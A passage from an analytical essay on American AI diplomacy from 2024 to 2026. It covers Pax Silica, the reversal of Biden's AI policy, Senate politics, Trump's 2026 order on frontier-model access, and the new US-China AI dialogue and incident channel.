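American money could change that. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. That is about 22 times what governments and private funders pledged for the first year of the International Network. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. Tanner and colleagues trace the money to a fund created by the CHIPS Act,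 the semiconductor law Biden signed in 2022. The new programme therefore partly repurposes money from before the reversal.

One planned use is a cargo system that would be tried first in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk, and speed qualifying cargo through customs. If the trial succeeds, the State Department plans to extend the system to other Pax Silica members. The department offered up to $50 million and closed applications on 20 August, but as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

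### Why a reluctant leader might still run a club

The Panama system would be a club good, because customs officers could let members' cargo through and make everyone else's wait. This matters a great deal to a leader that does not want to pay for others.

Suppose such a system costs 100 and is worth 30 to the leading power and 12 to each of ten partners. If every country can use it without paying, the leading power loses 70 by supplying it alone. If the leading power can exclude countries that don't contribute, it can charge each partner 8. It then collects 80, pays the remaining 20 itself and gains 10, while each partner gains 4. A government that has lost interest in public goods may therefore still be willing to provide club goods, and American policy broadly moved in this direction between 2024 and 2026.

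In return for joining the club, partners could screen Chinese investment or tighten their export controls, and Washington would probably value either more than money. So far they have made no binding promise to do either, so the United States has opened the club without getting much in return.

China is the main outsider, although the San Francisco signatories did not name it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle". American officials had said at the launch that the partnership was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies*. That is plausible for the work on minerals, since a country can reduce its dependence on Chinese supplies without cutting China off from anything. It is harder to reconcile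 with the effort to keep sensitive technology away from hostile actors, which requires excluding someone.

Rivalry with China does not explain every absence. Canada and the European Union had only guest status at the launch, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The EU has since joined. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism of the group for leaving out Canada and Mexico, both of which trade heavily with the United States.

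### A growing group with light duties

For chips, Stone, Slantchev and London's model suggests something like a selective group run by the strongest state. But they expected a powerful leader to demand a lot from a few partners, and Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in eight months while requiring almost nothing of its members.

The San Francisco Declaration fits the model better. When the United States asked for something more specific, ten governments signed, compared with 25 for the original declaration and 35 for the vague statement on AI opportunity. However, the declaration was less than three weeks old at the start of December, and more governments may still sign. The working groups will be a better test, because common export controls would cost members sales.

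Many governments also had their own reasons to take part. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) attributes Japan's membership to the importance it places on economic security and on working with like-minded countries. Japan depends on American protection, so that statement doesn't rule out deference, but a country that imports most of its minerals would have reason to want safer supplies even without an American threat.

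Domestic opposition may matter more once the group starts to build things. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. In Putnam's terms, a project that needs land, power and water has many more ratifiers than a declaration, which a president can sign almost alone.

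### Abdication or redirection

Futurium's *The United States in the Age of AI*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, calls the United States a superpower "in a world it gave away", but its main criticism is that Washington is seeking dominance by confrontational means and losing its allies' trust. This criticism of how the United States leads is easier to defend than the claim that it stopped leading, because Washington convened two summits, recruited two dozen partners and offered to pay for a customs system in Panama.

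Kindleberger's theory fits this evidence only if a state's willingness to lead can differ by type of good. The United States withdrew from much of the joint testing in 2025, but over the following year it put its diplomatic effort into goods from which it could exclude others. Its willingness to lead had declined only for goods that it could not keep from others.

Defenders of the new policy think secure supply and wide adoption are the goods that matter most. A country without chips or electricity gains nothing from AI, however well tested the models are. Countries also share a vulnerability, because so much of the supply passes through ASML, TSMC and Chinese mineral refiners. The State Department argued in November that no country could secure its supply alone. Outsiders would get some of the benefit, since a new refinery in a Pax Silica member country would make a Chinese export ban less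 harmful to every buyer. Bean acknowledges complaints that Pax Silica is unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

This is a good argument for Pax Silica, but it does not show that the group can replace joint work on risk. Neither the original declaration nor the June statement contains the word "safety", and neither provides for tests of dangerous capabilities or for governments to share accident reports. The technology security group proposed in San Francisco might take up such work, but the State Department described its purpose in terms of theft, disruption and hostile control.

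Governments were still addressing the risks of frontier models separately. Five days before the San Francisco signing, the Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. China's absence is a particular problem for this effort. A club can secure its members' chips without China, but Werbach thinks that neither the United States nor China can fully address the risks of AI on its own.

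Other critics doubt that the United States will reliably supply what it offers. According to Scott and Pan, partners fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" on American AI systems to force a diplomatic concession. Such fears encourage governments to favour local suppliers and keep data at home. According to a Euronews report that Tao cites, France has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, argued in July 2026 that an American embargo on Anthropic's latest models had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting AI.

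These worries have not yet driven many governments away. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands all joined Pax Silica in June, and Britain signed in San Francisco even though Washington had paused their bilateral deal the year before. Scott and Pan thought that a turn away from American suppliers was still more a risk than a reality in early 2026. But membership requires almost nothing of a government and leaves it free to buy elsewhere. Its contracts for data centres and cloud services will be better evidence than its signature of whether it trusts American supply.

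## Whether the president or domestic constraints produced the reversal

In 2025 the Trump administration courted foreign customers and supply-chain partners but lost interest in much of the safety diplomacy it had inherited. Putnam's theory allows for two explanations. The president may have blocked cooperation that the rest of the country would have accepted, or the country may never have been ready to accept it, in which case Biden had gone ahead without enough support.

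### What one signature could end

Biden made most of his AI policy without Congress. The requirement that developers report safety tests did rest on a statute, the Defense Production Act, but the president decided whether to use it for that purpose. The act remained in force after the revocation, and a later president could use it to demand the same reports.

By July 2024 Biden's order had also led to guidance on how federal agencies should use AI in matters such as government benefits, and to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI (Defense One, 2024). The White House can rewrite guidance within weeks, but repealing a final rule usually takes much longer because the agency has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review.

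The voluntary agreements with companies outlasted the compulsory reports. On 29 August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety research and testing. Trump's revocation did not cancel them, and Tanner and colleagues still listed both companies among CAISI's partners in 2026. Scale AI announced a partnership with the institute on 10 February 2025, three weeks after the revocation and a day before Vance spoke in Paris. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites the 2024 agreements as evidence that companies led the government's safety work. If that is right, the companies had little reason to want the testing to stop.

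| Part of the policy | What it rested on | Who could end it | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports from developers | Biden's order, using the Defense Production Act | The president | Trump cancelled the instruction |
| AI Safety Institute | A decision by Biden's administration | The administration | Trump's administration kept it under a new name |
| Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Consent of the institute and the companies | Either side | Both companies still had agreements in 2026 |
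| CHIPS Act money | A statute | Congress | The administration planned to use some of it for Pax Silica |

The policy's weak legal basis explains how Trump could cancel the reporting requirement on his first day, but not why he wanted to, since he kept the institute, which he could have closed almost as easily.

### A treaty that never reached the Senate

In September 2024 the United States signed the first binding international treaty on AI, which requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use the technology. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, ran the negotiations. The United States had no vote, but *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found from interviews that American officials and the European Commission dominated the talks.

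The signature alone did not bind the United States to the treaty's terms. Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* explains that an agreement takes effect for the country only after the president ratifies it or formally consents in another way. Neither Biden nor Trump did so. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, showed in October 2026 that the United States had neither ratified nor renounced the convention. Of the 21 signatories, only the European Union had ratified it, and the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect.

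The convention apparently never went to the Senate either. When a president submits a treaty, it goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). In August 2026 the convention was not on the committee's public list, *Treaties*. The list shows action in December 2024 on an agreement about marine life on the high seas, and action on a legal assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates six days before Biden left office, so his administration was still dealing with other treaties after it signed the convention.

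The Biden administration did not submit the convention to the Senate, but this is weak evidence of what senators would have accepted. Officials may have expected to lose a Senate vote. Jimmy Carter complained in his memoirs, which Putnam quotes, that because 34 senators can block a treaty, "many treaties are never considered for ratification". DataGuidance's *CoE Convention on AI* (2024) also predicted that ratification would be harder in federal countries such as the United States. But the administration had only four and a half months left in office, and it may have planned to join by executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate as a treaty.

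The negotiations are better evidence of a domestic constraint. The European Union wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a government opted out. American officials would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them, and said Washington could sign only if each government could choose whether to cover other companies. Congress had not settled its own approach to AI, and the officials did not want to promise more than existing law allowed. Britain, Canada and Japan supported them, and the treaty gave governments that choice.

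This is the bargaining advantage that Putnam expected a small win-set to bring. He also warned that negotiators have reason to understate what their constituents would accept, so American officials may have exaggerated their difficulties. But their position varied with their legal powers. A president has much more control over national-security uses of AI than over private companies, and the officials wanted the treaty to cover those uses, partly to make it harder for countries like China to join. They gave way only because the European Union and others would not agree. Biden's negotiators seem to have followed the rule Carter described after the Bonn summit in 1978, when he said that each leader had been careful "not to promise more than he can deliver".

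The treaty required very little of American companies. Hoxtell reports that they realised early on that it would be largely uncontentious for them, and took little part in the talks. Corporate opposition is therefore a poor explanation for Trump's failure to ratify it.

### Parties, companies and voters

In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) promised in its platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The passage is two sentences long and appears between passages on cryptocurrency and space exploration. It does not mention model testing or other governments, so it committed the party to cancelling the order but not to abandoning joint safety work.

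Critics objected partly to Biden's method. In R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the think tank, called the platform's promise an unsurprising backlash against making AI law "by executive decree". A law that some Republicans had voted for would have been harder to attack on those grounds, and much harder to repeal.

Technology companies and investors gained influence after the election. Just Security reported that Meta, Amazon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Trump chose David Sacks, a former PayPal executive, as his AI adviser, and picked Jacob Helberg from the data company Palantir for the State Department. The donations cannot explain Trump's promise to cancel the order, because he made that promise a year earlier. They may have bought the donors access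 while his advisers were working out the rest of the policy.

Companies began to turn against regulation while Biden was still president. AI Now points out that OpenAI's Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but that by August 2024 his company was lobbying against a modest safety measure in California. The bill would have set documentation and review requirements for the largest AI developers. Eight Democratic members of Congress also objected to it, citing the state's "innovation economy", and the Democratic governor vetoed it. Biden would have met resistance in his own party if he had asked Congress for similar rules.

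Few voters treated AI as a top concern, so neither candidate had much electoral reason to choose one AI policy over the other. That left the next president free to act, but voters' lack of concern does not show which policy they would have approved. Polls on whether AI needs more regulation are only indirect evidence, since a person can want strict rules at home and still oppose a treaty. A poll about joint testing with other governments, taken before Trump took office in 2025, would be more useful.

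### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill. The provision would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving federal broadband money. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the vote a loss for Sacks and Kratsios, who had supported the moratorium, and said the measure had been a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

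Much of Trump's own party opposed the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' press release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed it. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn said the provision could let "Big Tech" keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Republicans on what the outlet called the "Tech Right" wanted the moratorium.

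The senators were less united than the margin suggests. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, Blackburn had agreed with Ted Cruz, the main Republican sponsor, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. Their deal collapsed during the all-night session before the vote. Since only one senator voted to keep the provision, many who had been willing to support some kind of pause must have voted to strike it.

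The vote is strong evidence that Congress would not simply remove AI rules for the president, but much weaker evidence that senators would have supported international safety work. They were defending state laws on matters such as child safety and consumer protection, and some of them might well have resisted foreign inspection of American laboratories.

After the defeat, the administration looked for other ways to limit state laws. It issued an executive order on a national AI framework, and the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In June 2026 a bipartisan draft bill proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override certain state laws. By then California and New York had passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report incidents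 and assess catastrophic risks, among other things. California passed its law after the governor vetoed the 2024 bill, so support for binding rules had not stayed at its earlier level.

This sequence fits the prediction that policy would change fastest where the president could act alone. Trump cancelled Biden's order in a day, but his advisers could not get the moratorium through a Senate that his party controlled. They then turned to an executive order and the courts, much as Roesch expected a government to do when its domestic principal rejects what it wants.

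### How well three explanations fit

**The president blocked cooperation that others would have accepted.** The best evidence is that Trump made no similar effort to get around Congress on safety diplomacy. He did not ask senators to approve the convention or look for a way to join without them. Joint testing did not need a vote in Congress, and leading companies had already agreed to have their models tested. If Harris had won and faced the same Congress, she could have kept the order and the American role in the joint exercises.

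There is less evidence that companies or senators would have accepted more demanding commitments. The companies' agreements covered testing by their own government, and no vote before or after the election showed that 67 senators would support a binding AI treaty. Trump's veto power also does not explain why he wanted to use it. His first administration issued orders in 2019 and 2020 that called for safe and responsible AI, and it joined the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, after deciding that membership would help reduce China's influence. Trump's opposition to cooperation therefore depended partly on what he thought the United States would gain.

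**Trump depended on a different coalition from Biden's.** Putnam uses the neutron bomb to illustrate how a leader's coalition limits policy choices. A Christian Democratic government in West Germany might have been able to ask the United States to deploy the weapon there, but a Social Democratic government would have found this nearly impossible. Many of Trump's supporters likewise disliked Biden's attention to bias and discrimination, and investors close to him wanted fewer rules. The change of coalition explains quite well why his administration attacked those parts of the policy but kept the security tests.

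The explanation works less well for the break with foreign partners, because few voters in either coalition cared much about AI diplomacy. Mattes attributed some of Biden's continuity with Trump on trade to their competition for the same blue-collar voters, so presidents from different parties sometimes answer to the same interests. The moratorium also showed that Trump's coalition disagreed about AI, since its investors wanted to get rid of state laws that its governors wanted to keep.

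One explanation is that the country would never have accepted much binding AI regulation, and Biden acted without securing domestic approval. This fits the failure to legislate, the limits that American negotiators placed on the convention, and the opposition of some California Democrats to binding rules. It also explains why the policy was so easy to undo. But Congress was no more willing to legislate in 2024 than in 2025, so its reluctance cannot explain why policy changed in January 2025. Biden's negotiators had also allowed for this constraint by leaving most private companies out of the convention's binding duties, and they had not promised foreign governments a law that Congress then refused to pass.

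Trump's own choice best explains the reversal, because most of the cooperation he gave up needed nobody else's approval. Biden's failure to secure a law made that choice easy to carry out, and the new coalition probably influenced which parts of the policy survived. But the evidence from the negotiations suggests that under either president, Congress would have been a serious obstacle to a binding treaty that covered American companies. A new president might therefore restore joint testing within weeks and still be unable to deliver such a treaty.

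### Defection without a broken promise

If the reversal was a defection, it was voluntary, because neither Congress nor the courts forced Trump to cancel Biden's order or lose interest in joint testing.

But the United States had formally promised very little. The convention came closest to a legal commitment. Under customary international law, a country that has signed a treaty should not undermine its purpose while deciding whether to ratify, but it has no duty to ratify. Trump has not withdrawn the signature, although he began withdrawing the country from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement on the first day of his second term.

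Other governments also had fair warning of the reversal. In December 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said Trump would take a "starkly" different approach to regulation. Putnam thought the separation of powers already made other countries warier of dealing with Washington, because Congress might refuse to approve a president's agreements. The events of 2025 gave them another reason to be wary, since a president could drop a policy that had never needed Congress's approval.

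Partners can lose a lot even when nobody breaks a promise. Mattes notes that governments accept the burdens of cooperation because they expect the benefits to last. A foreign testing institute that had trained staff and adapted its methods to work with the Americans could have lost much of that investment, with no agreement to enforce.

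## What the 2026 policy shift under the same president shows

In June 2026 Trump invited AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. In September he and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, set up a dialogue on the risks of AI. Little in the policy of early 2025 suggested that he would take either step. Trump was still president, so a change of leader cannot explain the shift.

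### Hacking models and a delayed order

By the spring of 2026, the best AI models had become very good at finding weaknesses in software. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had uncovered flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

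In May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment, adding to the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The May agreements are weak evidence of a new policy, because CAISI was already supposed to test frontier models in partnership with developers under the AI Action Plan. The new models probably made the work more urgent.

The administration was divided over who should do it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that in April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. The company had been quarrelling with the Pentagon and with David Sacks, a former White House adviser who the Asia Society says remains influential. Trump declined to sign an AI order on 21 May, reportedly after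 Sacks objected. He signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later.

### What the June order asks of developers

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

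Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether a model it was building would be covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government would choose these partners together, and might include power grid operators or banks, which could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers found them. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be before the public does.

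Unlike Biden's order, Trump's requires nothing of developers, and one clause rules out using it to create a licence or any other mandatory approval before release. However, a company that joins Trump's framework gives officials the model itself, whereas Biden's reporting rule gave them only documents. The framework's threshold is also based on what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger than Biden's computing threshold, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

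The order is good evidence that policy changed, but there is much less evidence about how agencies have carried it out or how much testing followed. The benchmark and the framework were due by 1 August. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order relied on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for a new centre to coordinate the repair of software flaws. According to the Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publication of its model evaluations while they implemented the order. In a briefing published on 11 August, Tanner and colleagues still found it unclear whether the new access would feed into CAISI's testing or run alongside it.

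### The memorandum and the dispute over Anthropic's model

On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced one of Biden's. It told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopted were reliable and controllable. According to Tanner and colleagues, it also proposed a reserve of specialists from private companies and ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

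By the end of June the Commerce Department had used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5. The Asia Society attributes the decision to fears that foreign adversaries and criminals could "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The Congressional Research Service, apparently referring to the same case, wrote that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

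The government had promised a voluntary system and imposed a compulsory ban within the same month. A developer might now join the voluntary framework hoping to avoid a ban, or stay out for fear that showing the government its model early would provoke one. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the Anthropic case would affect companies' willingness to take part.

### The dialogue with China

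The Biden administration had held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, and they went badly. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

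Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of their summit, but the Asia Society noted that Washington had made no matching statement. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The discussion did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

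Xi then made a state visit to the United States. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two results. It also said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese list still called it AI.

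The incident channel is the most practical of these results, but the governments have published few details about it. Berkowitz could not tell how serious an incident would have to be before the channel was used, or what one side would tell the other. Two months later the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

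On 10 November, Bessent outlined a fuller agenda for the dialogue, saying it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Assessing models before deployment is close to the purpose of the June order.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

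Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but later gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would stop a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would let a human launch an attack and leave the drones to choose every target.

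The Chinese account is more general and does not mention a military agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remained under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

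| Step in 2026 | What both governments reported | What one reported, or neither made clear |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | No joint account of an AI dialogue | China announced a dialogue |
| Trade talks, September | Talks on the economy and trade | China said the first AI dialogue took place there |
| State visit, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | When and how either side would use the channel |
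| Second exchange, November | A plan to hold it that month | Whether it took place |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | Support for human control of AI | Bessent described a specific military agreement |

By China's account, the two sides have therefore met for AI talks at least once. The second exchange was still due on 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions it.

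If Bessent's broader description is right, Shenzhen went further than Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But there is no agreed text, so it is safer to treat the Shenzhen outcome as a shared principle that each government can interpret for itself.

### Why policy moved

Trump's attitude in 2025 cannot explain the 2026 shift, because it would have left policy unchanged. A theory based only on power cannot explain it either, because the United States remained far ahead in computing. The new models are a more convincing cause. The June order measures danger by hacking ability, gives the main decisions to security agencies, and appeared within months of models that could find flaws experts had missed. If the administration had been responding to a general concern about AI, the order would probably have covered biological weapons too.

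The invented testing programme from earlier shows how this could happen without a change of president. Trump's government valued the programme at 40 and would not fund it at a cost of 100. If new hacking models raised that value by 70, to 110, the same government would fund it. But it would still test alone and keep the results to itself if sharing them gained the United States 5 and lost it 15 in advantage over rivals.

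The 2026 shift helps Kindleberger's theory, because a leader's willingness can rise with the danger it faces. It also makes the theory harder to use for forecasting, since an analyst would have to predict the danger as well as the leader. The shift may have had other causes. Officials had seen a year of the earlier policy, and Trump wanted results from his meetings with Xi. Britain's renewed interest in safety in the autumn fits a technical cause affecting several governments at once, although Britain could also have been responding to Washington.

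Coalition politics probably affected how far the policy moved. If Sacks did stop the May signing, he delayed the order by only twelve days, but he or his allies may also have changed its contents. The Asia Society notes that some people saw even voluntary review as the start of a licensing system, and the clause ruling out licences addresses that objection. Comparing the May draft with the June text would show whether the clause was a late concession or part of the original plan.

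The 2026 shift supports Putnam's idea of a leader's veto. Once Trump wanted talks with China, he could open them without congressional approval, and Congress had not changed. His own reluctance had therefore been the main American obstacle to talks. A treaty would be different because it would still need the votes of 67 senators.

The Asia Society stresses that neither country has an agency that clearly has both the technical skill and the authority to assess frontier models, an obstacle that would remain even if both leaders and their legislatures wanted a deal. In the United States, CAISI knows how to test models but has no power over their release. The NSA has more authority, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for early talks with China. Bessent has the president's trust but only a small staff to coordinate everyone else. The Asia Society therefore expects one or two years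 of gradual work, starting with narrow measures on risks such as hacking and biological weapons. Putnam counted government agencies among those who can block an agreement, but in this case they may be unable to carry one out.

### Little change for allies

The shift did much less to restore cooperation with allies. The June order does not mention allied governments or the International Network, and it gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consultative role. Because the new benchmark is classified, American officials will find it harder to share results with the Network. Close intelligence partners such as Britain might receive some results, but the order makes no provision for that.

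The ban on Fable 5 made matters worse for allies because its rule against foreign nationals applied to allied companies such as British banks as well as to Chinese spies. The Asia Society thought the ban might push governments to develop their own AI and companies to try open Chinese models, which an American export order could not take away. In June, the G7 leaders had discussed sharing information about AI incidents, but the United States formally agreed on an incident channel with China three months later.

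The United States has good reason to start with a rival, because its allies build few of the most dangerous models and so have less to warn it about. In Snidal's terms, China and the United States could form a *k*-group for some of the most serious risks, because both would gain from preventing an accident even if nobody else helped. Singer makes a similar case for narrow talks on misuse that neither government can contain alone. He adds that other protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, would need to be global.

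The talks with China also continued while the United States was trying to build groups without it. The day after Washington and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the declaration would affect the coming summit. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but said the two sides were in contact about the meeting, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). The leaders met three days later.

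### Whether a hawkish president had an advantage

Trump's reputation as a rival of China and an opponent of AI regulation may have protected him from the charge of weakness. This is the logic of the ratification premium, the extra concessions a dovish president must make to win approval at home. But the premium applies when a president needs other people's votes, and the 2026 talks didn't require a vote. Biden also opened AI talks with China and reached the Lima understanding without the Senate, so a dovish president could have done the same.

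Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. If this was a concession to critics of the talks who wanted a hard line, even a hawkish president had to offer them something in order to cooperate with China. But the move also followed a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia, so officials may have had a separate reason to act.

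Changes in China explain the better start at least as well. Singer reports that China had begun to invest more in AI safety, and that the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. The delegations had come to discuss different subjects in 2024, but in 2026 they left chips out and could concentrate on the models' dangers.

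### How large the shift was

A sceptic can fairly say little changed. Companies may refuse to give the government access, and "up to 30 days" could mean one day. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien collected reactions from colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. These colleagues mostly welcomed the order but wanted it to cover chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and AI that speeds up AI research. They also wanted the NSA to examine models that companies use internally and never release. One warned that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies allowed.

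Some of the testing was not new either. The Asia Society reports that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, in a top-secret setting. This work began under Biden and became established practice, so the 2026 shift was not simply a return to safety work that Washington had abandoned in 2025.

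The sceptic's case is strongest on the order and weaker on the rest of the year. The administration had shown with Fable 5 that it would compel a company when it was worried enough. It had also begun discussing the dangers of AI technology with China, while still demanding that allies keep that technology from China. Neither change restored Biden's programme, but together they show that American policy could move back towards managing risk under the president who had turned away from it.

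### Proposals in Congress

Congress could give the president more to offer foreign governments. During the negotiations on the Council of Europe convention, American officials would not promise more than existing law allowed. If Congress required developers to have their models tested before release, a president could promise other governments that testing without asking for a new law.

The Congressional Research Service describes two proposals that would move in this direction. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment, though its title suggests that it mainly addresses discrimination. A draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is closer to the subject of the June order, with provisions on transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models.

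These proposals are weak evidence that the American win-set is growing. A single member can introduce a bill, and a discussion draft has not even been introduced. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027. Committee votes or support from leaders of both parties would be stronger evidence.

Even a law on testing would not show that 67 senators wanted a treaty. Some senators might let American officials examine an American model but refuse the same access to foreigners, especially the Chinese. A bill allowing CAISI or the NSA to share test results with other governments would be better evidence of support for international cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the two proposals mentions no such provision.
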